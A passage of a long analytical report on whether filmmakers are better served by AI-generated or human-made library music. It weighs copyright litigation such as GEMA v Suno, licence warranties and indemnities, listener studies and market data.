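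A song from Audiio would hardly have helped her, because the rival could license the same song for $199 and Audiio's terms forbid customers to claim any copyright or trademark in it. Artlist also forbids customers to use its catalogue music in a trademark. The rival would have to pay for the song, and the song's owner could pursue anyone who didn't, but that protects the musician more than the bakery. An advertiser that needs a tune of its own is better off commissioning one.

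### Lawsuits over training

Some copyright owners complain that AI developers copied their songs to train models. This copying happens before a filmmaker enters a prompt, and the owners have sued the developers over it, not the developers' customers. In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York over the use of their recordings.

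The labels have since handled their lawsuits differently. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and licensed it recordings and compositions for a new service, according to Manatt's *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*. Warner settled with both Udio and Suno the following month. Universal continued its case against Suno, and Sony was still suing Udio in mid-2026, when Udio admitted it had taken audio from YouTube for training. The US music industry's case against Suno was still open at the end of July.

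In the US the argument is mostly about fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 two judges ruled for AI developers on training chatbots with books, but neither gave developers general permission. In the case against Anthropic, the judge accepted the training but not the company's library of pirated books. In the case against Meta, the judge stressed that the writers who sued had offered little evidence of market harm. Record labels may find that evidence easier to produce, because a generated song can replace a recorded one in the same advert.

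Both judges ruled before any trial, so their rulings don't support the music lawyer Chris Castle's claim in Hypebot that "theft" by Anthropic and Meta has been proven under cross-examination.

The most important ruling on music so far came from a Munich court on 31 July 2026. GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, had sued Suno over six compositions, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". The court largely upheld GEMA's claims, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). Nobody disputed that Suno had trained on the songs or that it had bypassed YouTube's technical protection to get them. Because the training took place in the United States, the German judges applied US law and found all four fair use factors favoured the composers. American judges don't have to follow the ruling, so it is weak evidence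 of how the labels' case against Suno will end.

According to Complete Music Update, GEMA chose only six songs to keep the evidence manageable, but Suno now effectively needs a licence for the society's entire repertoire. DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026) reports that the court also ordered Suno to disclose its revenue from the infringements and to pay damages, though the amount has not been decided. Suno can appeal.

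A lawsuit over AI training usually affects a filmmaker by changing the service she uses. Udio disabled downloads, and Suno stopped describing users' songs as "owned". The Munich injunction applies to Suno and doesn't require anyone to remove generated music from a finished film.

### What a training licence covers

Developers increasingly pay to avoid these disputes. The day after settling with Udio, Universal announced an alliance with Stability AI, which it had never sued, and promised tools that would be "fully licensed" and "commercially safe". Suno announced a licence from the music company BMG within three weeks of losing in Munich.

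GEMA launched a licensed dataset of its own in July. Its first customer, Klangio, gets around 178,000 sound files in more than 60 genres, with the rights to both the compositions and the recordings. One of GEMA's partners is Intervox Production Music, so music written for licensing libraries is already being sold for training. But GEMA offers the dataset to makers of tools whose output doesn't compete with the music they learn from, such as Klangio's, which turns recordings into sheet music. A developer building a rival to Artlist's generator would need another source of training data.

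A licence from one label covers only that label's music. It may not cover all the rights to a song, since a publisher often controls the composition and, as Manatt points out, several contributors may disagree about whether an AI company can use a recording. Permission to train an AI model on a song is also separate from permission for a customer to publish a copy of it.

Training only on licensed music reduces the risk of copying, because a model can't memorise a song that wasn't in its training data. This part of Adobe's sales pitch is sensible. The Next Web's *Adobe Firefly can now generate music, speech and sound effects* reports that Adobe trains its Firefly models on licensed and public domain material, and notes that the company's favourite phrase, "commercially safe", refers to legal exposure rather than sound. A generator trained on hit records before its developer bought licences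 doesn't offer the same assurance.

### When the output copies a song

A filmmaker faces more legal risk if the generated track itself contains someone else's melody. GEMA proved that this can happen. It prompted two older versions of Suno's model with each song's title, lyrics and style, ran each prompt between 4 and 176 times, and submitted the results that most resembled the originals to the court. The court had "no doubt" that listeners would recognise the songs. It concluded that the model had memorised them and that storing the model on German servers was itself copying.

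To show that Suno's model could reproduce famous songs, GEMA picked the closest match from as many as 176 attempts. This is good evidence of memorisation, but it does not show how often ordinary customers would get such close matches. Although the court considered the prompts simple and open-ended, someone who supplies the title and lyrics of "Forever Young" is likely to get something closer to it than someone who asks for calm piano. The filmmaker's risk is probably much lower than GEMA's examples suggest, though no published figure in the case shows how much lower.

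She would probably notice "Daddy Cool" in her charity film and throw the track away. An obscure folk tune is harder to catch, because neither she nor her client has heard it.

Suno argued that GEMA, as the user who wrote the prompts, was solely responsible for the copies. The judges disagreed and attributed the copies to the training data and the model's design. They regarded Suno as the main creator of the infringing output, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. This helps users, but a filmmaker who puts a generated track in an advert also copies it into the film and shows it to the public. GEMA had done neither, so the court had no reason to decide whether such a customer would be liable.

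In the United States, a licensee could be liable for using a copied track even if she didn't know it was a copy. Epidemic Sound warns that damages range from $750 to $150,000 per infringed work. It has a reason to mention the higher figure because it sells licences, but that figure applies only to wilful infringement. The usual maximum is $30,000, and the song's owner must qualify for these statutory damages to receive them.

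Imitating a recording's general sound is legally safer than copying its melody. US copyright in a recording covers the actual recorded sounds, so a generated track can have the same kind of drums and strings as a 1970s disco record without infringing the recording. If it also has the record's melody, it may infringe the composition. The same distinction applies when Audiio's customers use LinkMatch to find a human-made song that "sounds like" another.

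Courts in other countries may take a different view of memorisation. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court found that an image model did not contain copies of its training pictures. The Court of Appeal listed that case for 10 November 2026. GEMA also won a similar case in Munich in November 2025 over song lyrics in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI has appealed, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*. A filmmaker who distributes online can't choose one country's law, so she has to consider the strictest country where her film is likely to attract a claim.

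### What the sellers promise to pay

A warranty is a promise that something is true. If Audiio warrants that a song infringes nobody's rights and it turns out to be a copy, the customer can sue Audiio for breaking the promise. An indemnity is a promise to cover the customer's losses when someone else makes a claim, and often to handle the legal defence. A cap limits what the seller pays in either case.

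| Music | Promise about infringement | Indemnity for the customer | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiio catalogue, June 2025 | Use will not violate anyone's rights | None | The fee paid, such as $199 |
| Epidemic Sound catalogue | Published work stays cleared | In the Enterprise plan | $10,000 if licensed through Videobolt |
| Artlist catalogue | Artlist makes its "best efforts" to check | None in the Pro License | None in the Pro License |
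| Artlist AI output | No guarantee that it is original or non-infringing | None in the Pro License | None in the Pro License |
| Adobe's paid stock music | Adobe will defend infringement claims | Yes, with exclusions | $10,000 per track |
| Adobe's eligible Firefly output | Adobe will defend infringement claims | Yes, with exclusions | $10,000 per output or claim |

Audiio has the plainest warranty but one of the lowest caps on liability. A Pro subscriber who loses $20,000 because an Audiio song was stolen could recover at most $199, and would have to sue in Delaware. The cap makes an exception for "Audiio's liability for indemnification", but no clause gives Audiio any such liability. The only indemnity clause requires customers to cover Audiio's losses if they break the licence. Audiio also tells customers that the PDF licence they get with each download protects them against claims of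 misuse. The PDF is good evidence that Audiio gave permission, but it can't help much if Audiio had no right to give it.

Epidemic Sound offers its indemnity to businesses on the Enterprise plan, and its guide includes no similar promise for individual creators. Even a business's contract may cap liability, so the contract is worth checking. Videobolt's *Epidemic Sound*, the licence for people who get Epidemic's music through that video-making site, limits the two companies' combined liability to $10,000.

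Artlist treats catalogue music and AI-generated music differently. It says it might discover that a catalogue track violates someone's rights, and that it would then tell customers to stop using the track only in rare situations. With AI output, customers must review the result and make sure it respects other people's rights. A filmmaker can't check a track against every song ever written, so this clause mostly moves the risk to her. Artlist's Pro License predates the music generator, and the company's separate Terms of Use are also part of the contract.

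Adobe (2026) has the strongest written terms. The indemnity in its stock licence depends on whether the customer paid for the track, regardless of whether a person made it. Adobe sells some stock assets labelled "Generated with AI" and doesn't exclude them from the protection it gives other paid stock.

The indemnity has broad exclusions, though. Adobe won't cover a claim that arises from modifying the music or combining it with any other material, and every filmmaker combines music with pictures, while most also trim it. The indemnity should still apply to a claim that the melody is stolen, because that claim arises from the melody itself, but Adobe could use the wording to argue otherwise. The customer must also tell Adobe about a claim promptly, let it control the case and admit nothing without its consent. If the $10,000 cap includes the cost of Adobe's lawyers, it would cover little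 of a copyright lawsuit.

Adobe's indemnity for generated content has further conditions. It covers only the Firefly features on Adobe's list and, within Adobe's stock service, only output that the customer has paid credits to export. In its separate terms for generative AI, Adobe limits the Firefly indemnity to certain types of customer, such as subscribers to Creative Cloud for teams, and puts other companies' models under its terms for third-party services. Anyone relying on the indemnity for a generated soundtrack should check that Generate Music is on the list and that their subscription qualifies.

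### Insurance and clearance

Film producers can buy errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims such as copyright infringement. Broadcasters and distributors often require it. The insurer wants to know that the producer has permission for everything in the film, so the music supervisor collects documents showing each song's chain of title, which runs from its writers and performers to the company that licensed it.

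A generated track has no writers or performers at the start of that chain. Supervisors are receiving more and more generated tracks for films, adverts and games, according to Castle's account in Hypebot. Some sellers identify the tracks openly, but Castle says most misrepresent them or pitch them through aliases, invented artists and generic production libraries. A supervisor who passes such a track on may unknowingly misdescribe its origin to the insurer.

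Castle rejects the comparison with samples, the fragments of older recordings that musicians put into new ones. A producer can clear a sample because someone owns the original song and recording, whereas nobody outside the developer may know which songs shaped a generated track. But unlike a track with a sample, a generated track may contain no recognisable piece of any earlier song, even if a million songs shaped it. There may then be nothing in it to clear, though the supervisor can't easily prove that to an insurer.

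Castle believes developers should carry this burden, not supervisors. Castle is a committed critic who considers the training itself criminal, but the point does not depend on that view. A developer, unlike a supervisor, knows what its model was trained on and can test it for memorised songs.

Ownership is easier to document for human-made music than for AI-generated music, but how much easier depends on the library. Epidemic buys the financial rights to its tracks, so the chain of ownership is short, and its licence includes public performance. Audiio gets music from musicians, labels and publishers, and a song may have had several owners before Audiio receives it. If an AI-generated track entered the catalogue undetected under a musician's name, its documents would look as valid as any other track's.

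### When a generated track is the safer purchase

Human-made music can also infringe copyright. In 1976 a US court held that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed "He's So Fine", even though it accepted that the copying was subconscious. A library composer who writes something similar to a client's favourite song can infringe in the same way. A producer may forget where a drum loop came from. A guitarist who wrote half the chorus may never have signed the library's contract, which is a risk that a generated track doesn't have.

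A licence for human-made music also does not prevent automated complaints, which a wedding filmmaker is much more likely to face than a lawsuit. Video sites scan uploads for registered recordings, and Artlist tells customers they may receive claims from Artlist itself if they forget to register their channel or video with it. Audiio uses a dollar sign to mark songs it has checked for YouTube monetisation. A new AI-generated track is unlikely to be registered unless another user got the same output and registered it.

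Because the risk of a claim is small for either kind of music, the contract can matter more than who made the track. Suppose, for illustration, that a generated track is three times as likely as a human-made one to lead to a claim. Suppose also that Audiio pays at most $199 toward a claim over the human-made track, and that an Adobe indemnity applies to the generated one and pays up to $10,000. If a claim costs $8,000 in all, Audiio's customer loses $7,801 and Adobe's loses nothing. If it costs $50,000, Audiio's customer loses $49,801 and Adobe's loses $40,000, but Adobe's customer is three times as likely to face the claim, so the human-made track has the lower expected loss. The expected losses are equal when a claim costs about $14,900.

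A freelancer making short online films, whose worst realistic outcome is a modest settlement, might therefore be safer with the generated track. A studio with a cinema release would have more to lose and would also need an insurer's approval. It should prefer a human-made track with good documents and ask for a much higher cap.

For most buyers, an Audiio song is a safer choice than music from Artlist's generator. The song comes with at least a warranty and a licence from someone who says they hold the rights, while Artlist does not guarantee that the generator's output is original or free of infringement. Audiio could improve its position against Adobe by adding an indemnity of its own. If Audiio is as confident in its catalogue as Read's letter suggests, promising to cover the first $10,000 of any claim should cost it very little.

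## Whether audiences respond differently to human-made music

A filmmaker might accept a weaker indemnity in return for music that made her film better. Read promises such an improvement, claiming that human experience takes a project "from good to great". The claim is partly about the film's audience, and researchers have tested much of what it implies. They have examined whether listeners can tell generated music from human-made music, whether they respond differently to the two without being told the source, and whether a label alone changes their response. Blind responses matter most to Audiio's customers, since a film's audience rarely learns where the soundtrack came from.

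### Telling the two apart

In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos played two fully AI-generated tracks and one human-made track to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked them which were AI-generated. Deezer (2025), which commissioned the survey, reported that 97% failed to identify them correctly.

Deezer doesn't explain how it scored the answers. If participants had to get all three tracks right, those who couldn't hear a difference and guessed should have succeeded one time in eight, or 12.5%. Only 3% of all participants succeeded. Perhaps most of them misjudged the same track, or many answered that they didn't know. All three samples were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). With so few tracks, the result may depend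 heavily on which ones Ipsos played.

Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025), in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, found that listeners' ability to recognize AI-generated music can vary widely with the choice of track. They asked listeners to identify the generated track in two pairs. 57% got it right with an upbeat pair, but only 14% did with a calm pair, where 80% thought the human producer's piece came from AI.

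*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) used more songs and a more careful design. The researchers paired songs by independent artists, collected in 2019, with songs Suno users had posted on Reddit. Some pairs were random, and others were closely matched in sound and genre. The researchers counted only the 308 listeners who recognised Beethoven's Fifth Symphony in a final attention check and knew none of the other songs.

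When listeners named one song as generated, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, which is no better than guessing. They were right 66% of the time for similar pairs and 75% for similar pairs with lyrics. Of all answers, 43% were "both", "neither" or "can't tell", which were always wrong. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years and those who already knew about AI music did better. In their comments, listeners often mentioned the voices.

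An editor comparing two piano tracks for the same scene is in roughly the same position as a listener comparing a similar pair. Her audience hears only one of the tracks, usually under speech and often without a singer, so it probably has less chance of noticing whether the music is AI-generated. But people can respond to a difference they can't identify, so researchers also need to directly compare how audiences respond to human-made and AI-generated music.

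### The same videos with different soundtracks

*Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media* (Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez, 2025) describes the experiment closest to Audiio's business. In spring 2024, 88 people in and around Barcelona watched 14 clips of up to 23 seconds each. The clips included an ice cream advert, a film trailer, a skiing video and footage of wild animals.

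Ten other people had first watched the clips in silence. They rated how pleasant and how arousing (emotionally intense) each one felt, and suggested keywords and musical styles. The researchers used these answers to make three sets of soundtracks:

- For the human-made set, ChatGPT searched 110 excerpts of existing film music for the one whose emotional ratings came closest to each clip's.
- For the first generated set, ChatGPT turned the keywords and styles into detailed prompts for Stable Audio, a generator from Stability AI.
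- For the second generated set, ChatGPT wrote the prompts from the emotional ratings alone.

Each participant heard only one set. Participants rated their response after every clip, and an eye tracker and a skin sensor recorded physical signs of attention and arousal. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Human film music | Generated from keywords | Generated from emotion ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
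| Pleasantness (1–9) | 5.44 | 5.39 | 5.48 |
| Arousal (1–9) | 4.93 | 5.40 | 5.56 |
| Fit with the video (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.76 | 3.43 |
| Familiarity (1–5) | 3.31 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Pupil width (mm) | 4.20 | 4.37 | 4.31 |
| Blinks per minute | 14.1 | 16.8 | 11.6 |
| Skin resistance (kilohms) | 345 | 439 | 287 |

Viewers found the clips equally pleasant with all three soundtracks, but they found both generated sets more arousing and less familiar than the film music. Fišer and colleagues give no standardised effect sizes, but their averages and standard deviations imply gaps of about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations on these two measures, which psychologists usually call small. The gaps are also less certain than they look, because the analysis appears to treat all 1,232 ratings as independent, although each person gave 14.

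The physical measurements are harder to interpret. Wide pupils can mean excitement, effort or surprise. High skin resistance usually means low arousal, yet the keyword group had the highest resistance and reported more arousal than the film music group. The groups also contained different people, and pupil size varies from person to person. The published standard deviations for pupil width are about 6 or 7 millimetres, larger than the average pupil, so those figures must contain an error.

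The ratings for fit are the most useful to a filmmaker. Music generated from keyword prompts fit the clips better than the human film music, which scored slightly higher than music generated from emotion ratings alone. The largest gap was between the two generated sets, so the quality of the description mattered at least as much as whether a person had composed the music.

The comparison was a little unfair to human music, though, because ChatGPT chose by matching numbers, whereas an Audiio customer chooses by ear from a much larger catalogue. Fišer and colleagues suggest that viewers may prefer the film music because it felt more familiar, but they didn't ask participants which soundtrack they preferred or check whether participants recognised the excerpts from actual films.

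### An advert and a brief

Iversen (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Music Generation in Marketing and Consumer Response*, measured people's behavior rather than their feelings. Iversen made a 15-second animated advert for a German paint company and ran it on Facebook and Instagram for ten days in autumn 2024. One version had a track from Suno and the other a royalty-free track from the website Pixabay. Iversen used "Chill melodic lofi beat" as both the Suno prompt and the Pixabay search term.

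The advert with music generated by Suno got 206 clicks from 23,055 impressions, a rate of 0.89%. The advert with the Pixabay track got 246 from 29,625, or 0.83%. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.46), but the confidence interval runs from 0.10 percentage points in favour of the Pixabay track to 0.23 in favour of Suno's. Generated music could therefore have reduced clicks by about 12% or increased them by about 28%, and either would matter to an advertiser. Some people may also have scrolled past with the sound off.

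For the same thesis, Iversen gave Suno, Stable Audio and a human producer a brief for "Happy, upbeat, summer hip-hop" in a drink commercial. Forty-one people then rated the three tracks without video and without knowing who or what had made them. On a five-point scale, the human track scored about a point higher than Suno's for creativity. Suno's scored 4.05 for following the brief, against 2.85 for the human track, and the two were close in overall satisfaction. For a commercial, following the brief may well matter more than originality. However, the test included only one human-made track, which is a very small sample of human music.

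Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's results support Audiio's position more. They gave Suno and a human producer the same briefs for a calm piece and an upbeat one, and 152 people heard all four tracks. In the group that got no labels, 69% preferred the generated calm track, but only 51% thought it was more effective at calming people. With the upbeat music, 39% preferred the generated track and 12% thought it was more effective.

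An editor usually chooses music for its effect on a scene, so effectiveness may matter more to her than whether people would choose to hear the track again. If this result holds for other music, liking scores understate the value of human-made tracks. But the experiment had only one human track and one generated track for each mood, and the researchers used the first track that Suno produced, whereas a customer could have tried again. The producer and Ray Chaudhuri both work for Myndstream, a company that makes music for wellness.

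Experiments with more music are inconclusive. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviews 18 listener studies. In one of them, by Qi, Song and Yu, 283 people tried to identify the emotion in 16 human and 16 Suno pieces. They recognised ecstasy, rage and terror more accurately in the human music, but grief about equally well in both. By contrast, *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports that people who didn't know the source were more likely to want to hear generated pop and dance songs again than human-made ones.

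### Older generators, short clips and averages

All these experiments with actual generators predate the models that Google and Suno released in 2026. Generator quality greatly affects the results. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) gave similar prompts to Suno 3.5 and Stable Audio 2.0, and listeners rated Suno's tracks about 0.6 points higher on a five-point scale. Fišer and colleagues also used Stable Audio, and say that a much better version came out after they collected their data. The advantage human music had in some of these tests may therefore have shrunk.

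The clips were also short, at 23 seconds. That is long enough to test whether music suits a shot of a skier, but too short to test a theme that returns at the end of a documentary, when the audience knows what has happened to the people in it. A composer's judgement might matter more there, though that is an untested guess.

Average ratings can hide differences between the best tracks. Suppose nine of ten catalogue tracks score 3 out of 5 with viewers and the tenth scores 5, while ten generated tracks score 3.5 each. The generated tracks have the higher average, 3.5 against 3.2, but an editor who can recognise the best track gets a better film from the catalogue. "Great" is a claim about the best tracks, which these experiments weren't designed to find. The best track could also be a generated one, since an editor can generate fifty and keep one.

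None of these researchers measured an advert's effect on sales or the quality of a film as a whole. Iversen's click data come closest to a commercial result, but people can click on an advert without buying the paint.

### What a label changes

Labels can affect how people listen even when the music stays the same. In *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) played 300 Americans eight piano clips, four composed by people and four by the software AIVA. The researchers labelled each clip "Human" or "AI" regardless of its actual composer. Participants imagined a story while listening to 57% of the clips labelled human and 50% of those labelled AI. Their engagement with those stories was 3.42 on a six-point scale for clips labelled human and 3.23 for those labelled AI. The actual composer made no significant difference to either result. Software performed all the clips, so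 the experiment compared compositions and not human performances.

Stammer and colleagues found a similar pattern with 178 people and 76 generated tracks. People who thought the tracks came from film soundtracks rated them 3.18 out of 5 on average, while those who knew they were generated rated them 2.88. The word "soundtrack" may have encouraged people to expect emotional music, so the gap might not be entirely about AI.

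When the researchers adjusted for participants' attitudes to AI and other traits, the estimated gap was 0.21 points and no longer statistically significant. They conclude that attitudes explain most of the gap. But the confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.43, so the label could have had no effect or one as large as the original gap.

Other researchers found that people didn't respond less favourably to music they were told was made by AI. Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026), in *Moral echoes*, told 400 people that a song came either from a human musician or from an AI model. Their emotional responses and ratings of beauty, liking and creativity didn't differ, though the experiment could have missed a difference as small as the one Wu and Holmes found in engagement. In Singapore, Chia, Hartanto and Tong put random labels on eight AI-generated pop songs, and the 64 students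 in the study reported more positive emotion for the ones labelled AI. PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias in new pop music* cautions that the sample was small and may not represent other cultures.

Genre may explain some of the disagreement. According to He and Sun, Shank and colleagues found in experiments that an AI label lowered liking for classical music but had little consistent effect on electronic music, perhaps because people already expect electronic music to come from machines. Friedrichsen and colleagues found that disclosure reduced people's wish to hear a song again and their willingness to pay for it, mostly among pop listeners, but a separate experiment with electronic dance music showed no such effect. If this carries over to film, an AI label would hurt a charity's piano score more than a technology advert's synthesiser track.

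Labels also seem to change considered judgements, such as liking and quality, more reliably than they change what people feel. This is the conclusion of He and Sun's review, and Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's experiment is consistent with it. When they falsely labelled Suno's calm track as human-made, 72% of listeners preferred it, compared with 41% when the label was correct. The labels had no significant effect on which track people thought was more effective.

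### What people say they want

People are much more hostile to generated music when asked their opinion of it than when they listen to it. *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (University of Dayton, 2026) describes three experiments by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe. When asked in general terms, 88% of consumers preferred human-made music. But within a minute of hearing a generated song, they rated it as highly as people who thought a human had made it. They were still 15–25% less willing to endorse it, for example by sharing it or looking up the artist.

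Edelblum and Poe's results are a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask for opinions without playing any music. In Deezer's survey, 40% of people who stream music said they would skip a fully AI-generated track without listening, but Edelblum and Poe's results suggest that many of them would enjoy it if they heard it first.

Surveys by companies that sell to creators are weaker evidence still. Uppbeat, which licenses music and other material to online creators, surveyed 1,792 creative professionals and interviewed 13 more in early 2026. *Where Artists Draw the Line On AI* (Houghton, 2026) reports that only 6.7% found fully AI-generated content acceptable, while almost 60% were happy to use AI as an assistant. "Content" could mean a whole video, so the 6.7% figure doesn't show how many would accept a generated soundtrack in a film they had shot themselves.

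Uppbeat's report also describes audiences quietly rejecting generic, automated content, but Uppbeat surveyed video creators, not viewers. Creators who dislike AI may notice viewers who agree with them and overlook the rest. Uppbeat also had a commercial interest in the answers, since the respondents are its market. The survey is therefore very weak evidence of how audiences will respond, though it is reasonable evidence of what some creators will tell a supplier, and so of what Audiio's customers might want to buy.

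### What viewers would have to know

People may care who made the music even if they can't hear the difference. One of Stammer's participants wrote that generated music "undermines and abuses artists", an objection that doesn't depend on how the music sounds. Someone who shares that objection may enjoy a film less after learning that its score was generated, or more after learning that a pianist was paid.

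Audiences can respond to the source of the music only if someone tells them about it. A filmmaker who wants to benefit from an Audiio track being human-made has to state that a person made it, either in the credits or beside the video. The musician's name alone is not enough, because generated songs can have invented singers. Clients are easier to inform, because the filmmaker can tell them before they approve the film.

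Labelling only generated music would help less than it seems. A third group in Stammer and colleagues' study knew that AI had made some of the tracks and had to guess which. They rated the music 2.87, almost the same as the group who knew that all of it was generated. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, found that 71 musically trained listeners rated melodies higher when they believed a human had composed them, even among the generated melodies. If viewers start to suspect that any soundtrack could be generated, they might rate human-made music lower too, unless it carries its own trusted label.

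A label that said only "human" or "AI" would also leave out a lot. Friedrichsen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act lets a musician generate lyrics or backing without labelling them, as long as a person keeps final oversight. A viewer who objects to generated backing therefore couldn't tell from a missing label whether a song contains any. The music supervisor Frederic Schindler has proposed a "Music Facts" label, modelled on American nutrition labels, with four mandatory categories of origin, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. If musicians filled it in honestly, it could distinguish a generated song from a band's recording with one generated drum part.

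Audiences would have reason to doubt a "human-made" label. A false "human" label made Suno's calm track more popular, so a seller could gain from lying, and few listeners would recognize the lie by ear. A filmmaker who credits Audiio for human-made music would be asking her audience to trust a detector that Audiio hasn't named.

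## Whether a human-only library can compete and pay musicians

To survive, Audiio needs enough filmmakers to keep paying for its catalogue, but it doesn't need to convince every viewer that a person wrote the soundtrack. One prediction is that cheap generated music will take the buyers who need only adequate background music, such as a company making an internal training film. The opposite prediction is that as generated music becomes more common, buyers will place more value on a catalogue they know people made.

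Both could be right about different buyers. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a theoretical market in which AI hollows out the middle and a segment for human work survives. Audiio presents itself as part of the surviving segment, but its $199 annual subscription is priced in the middle, above the free music in an editing app and far below the cost of a composer.

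### What video makers already use

Berklee's *In Sync* (2026), a survey of 1,003 video creators, musicians, marketers and music supervisors in the United States, found that 32.7% had used AI-generated music as the final track in published work.

Their number shows that generated music is past the experimental stage, but it is a poor measure of lost licences. It counts someone who used a generated track once the same as someone who uses one every day. It also doesn't show what respondents would have used otherwise, which might have been a paid library, a free track or no music at all. 92.2% of respondents put their own original music into videos in some form, which is surely not true of most people who make corporate films.

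In Berklee (2026), only 19% of respondents mentioned generative AI tools when asked where they get music for videos. The gap between 19% and 32.7% may mean that many people tried a generator without making it a regular source, though the two questions also differed. The most popular sources were sounds saved from TikTok and Instagram (45.5%), YouTube's audio library (41.4%) and the library in their editing app (34.6%).

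Paid libraries had already lost much of this market to free or bundled music. Audiio's customers who work for clients are less likely to switch to it, because permission to use a song on TikTok often doesn't extend to a client's advert. An AI music generator with a commercial licence removes that obstacle, so it may threaten Audiio more than the free libraries did.

### A forecast from 2024

In December 2024 CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, forecast that AI-generated music would account for around 60% of music libraries' revenues by 2028. CISAC used the forecast to call for regulation in its *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024), so it had a reason to welcome a high number.

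CISAC hired the consultancy PMP Strategy to produce the *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024). PMP Strategy interviewed about 50 people from the music and audiovisual industries between July and September 2024 and held workshops with CISAC's members. It then estimated the size of each part of the market in 2023, extended past growth to 2028, and chose the share that AI-generated music would take. For business uses of music, which include films, adverts, social media and shops, that share was 57%, worth about €5 billion. The result dep ​ends much more on what experts expected in 2024 than on any record of what buyers had done.

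PMP Strategy also expected some libraries to produce generated tracks themselves, so part of the €5 billion would go to companies like Artlist, and the 57% isn't a forecast of what libraries will lose. A library that refuses to sell generated music would compete for the other 43%.

There is no later figure to check that share against directly, but another part of the forecast can be compared with royalty totals. PMP Strategy expected AI to put 24% of music creators' royalties at risk in 2028, or about €4 billion, compared with a world without generative AI. That would leave creators with between €12 billion and €13 billion. They had already collected €12.59 billion in 2024, up 7.2% from 2023, according to Music Week's *CISAC* (2025). If the two figures count the same income, the forecast implies almost no growth between 2024 and 2028.

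Royalty collections for creators of all kinds rose by a further 11% or so, partly because of a one-off boost from the American body that collects streaming royalties for songwriters (Schlinger, 2026, *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*). In the United States, record companies' sync revenue rose in the first half of 2026, and their overall revenue rose by 6.9% (Connelly, 2026, *RIAA Reports $6 Billion In Mid-Year Recorded Music Revenue*).

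These totals show that generated music hasn't yet caused a general collapse in musicians' income. They show very little about licensing libraries, because most of the money comes from streaming, broadcasting and well-known songs. Epidemic Sound's artists have to leave their collecting societies, so CISAC's totals exclude what Epidemic pays them. Epidemic's growth in early 2026, with a human-made catalogue, is better evidence that buyers haven't abandoned libraries, but it comes from one company that also sells AI tools.

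### A stock image site that admitted AI

The closest natural experiment comes from a large stock image marketplace that serves businesses, bloggers and journalists. Like Audiio's customers, they pay a subscription and search by keyword to find material for a project. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The site excluded AI images from content that features real brands, such as Starbucks or Tesla, because of copyright concerns.

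That exception gave Goldberg and Lam a comparison group. For *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), they collected about 3.3 million images under 1,841 keywords, 395 of which were mostly about brands. They treated each keyword as a small market and compared the open markets with the brand markets over the same months. Suppose uploads made without AI fell by 5% in the brand markets and 25% in the open ones. Something that affected the whole site, such as a weak year for advertising, probably caused the 5% fall, and the researchers would attribute the remaining fall of about a fifth to the new policy.

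The method works only if the site can tell which images are AI-generated. Staff and software screened every upload, and the site suspended sellers who lied. The table gives the results from the 2025 paper alongside newer estimates that Goldberg presented in May in *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026).

| Change due to the policy | 2025 paper | 2026 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All images uploaded | +119% | +136% |
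| Images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| All active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| All sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

(Some accounts give smaller increases for the 2025 paper. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, reports 78% more images, for example. That number is the paper's coefficient on a logarithmic scale, 0.786, which corresponds to an increase of 119%.)

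Both sets of estimates support the first prediction. Customers bought more images in total but over a quarter fewer of those made without AI, so many evidently considered an AI image a good enough replacement.

The loss to human artists is more certain than the growth of the market. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when or how often, so they assumed that each sale happened in the month of upload. When they spread the sales over later months, the increase in total sales shrank from 48% to 13%, while the fall in sales of images made without AI stayed at about a third. Artists moving from the open markets into the brand markets could also have made the losses look larger than they were, but the results were similar when they chose comparison markets with less overlap.

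Not every human artist lost sales. In the 2026 estimates, sales of images made without AI fell by 28% and the number of artists making them fell by 29%, so average sales per remaining artist hardly changed. Goldberg told Waikar that "the good ones stay and the bad ones leave." "Good" here means resembling images that had sold before, according to a model trained on past sales, so an unusual artist with few buyers would count as bad. The 2025 paper also found that sales became more concentrated among the artists who still worked without AI, so a few of them may have gained sales even though the average hardly changed.

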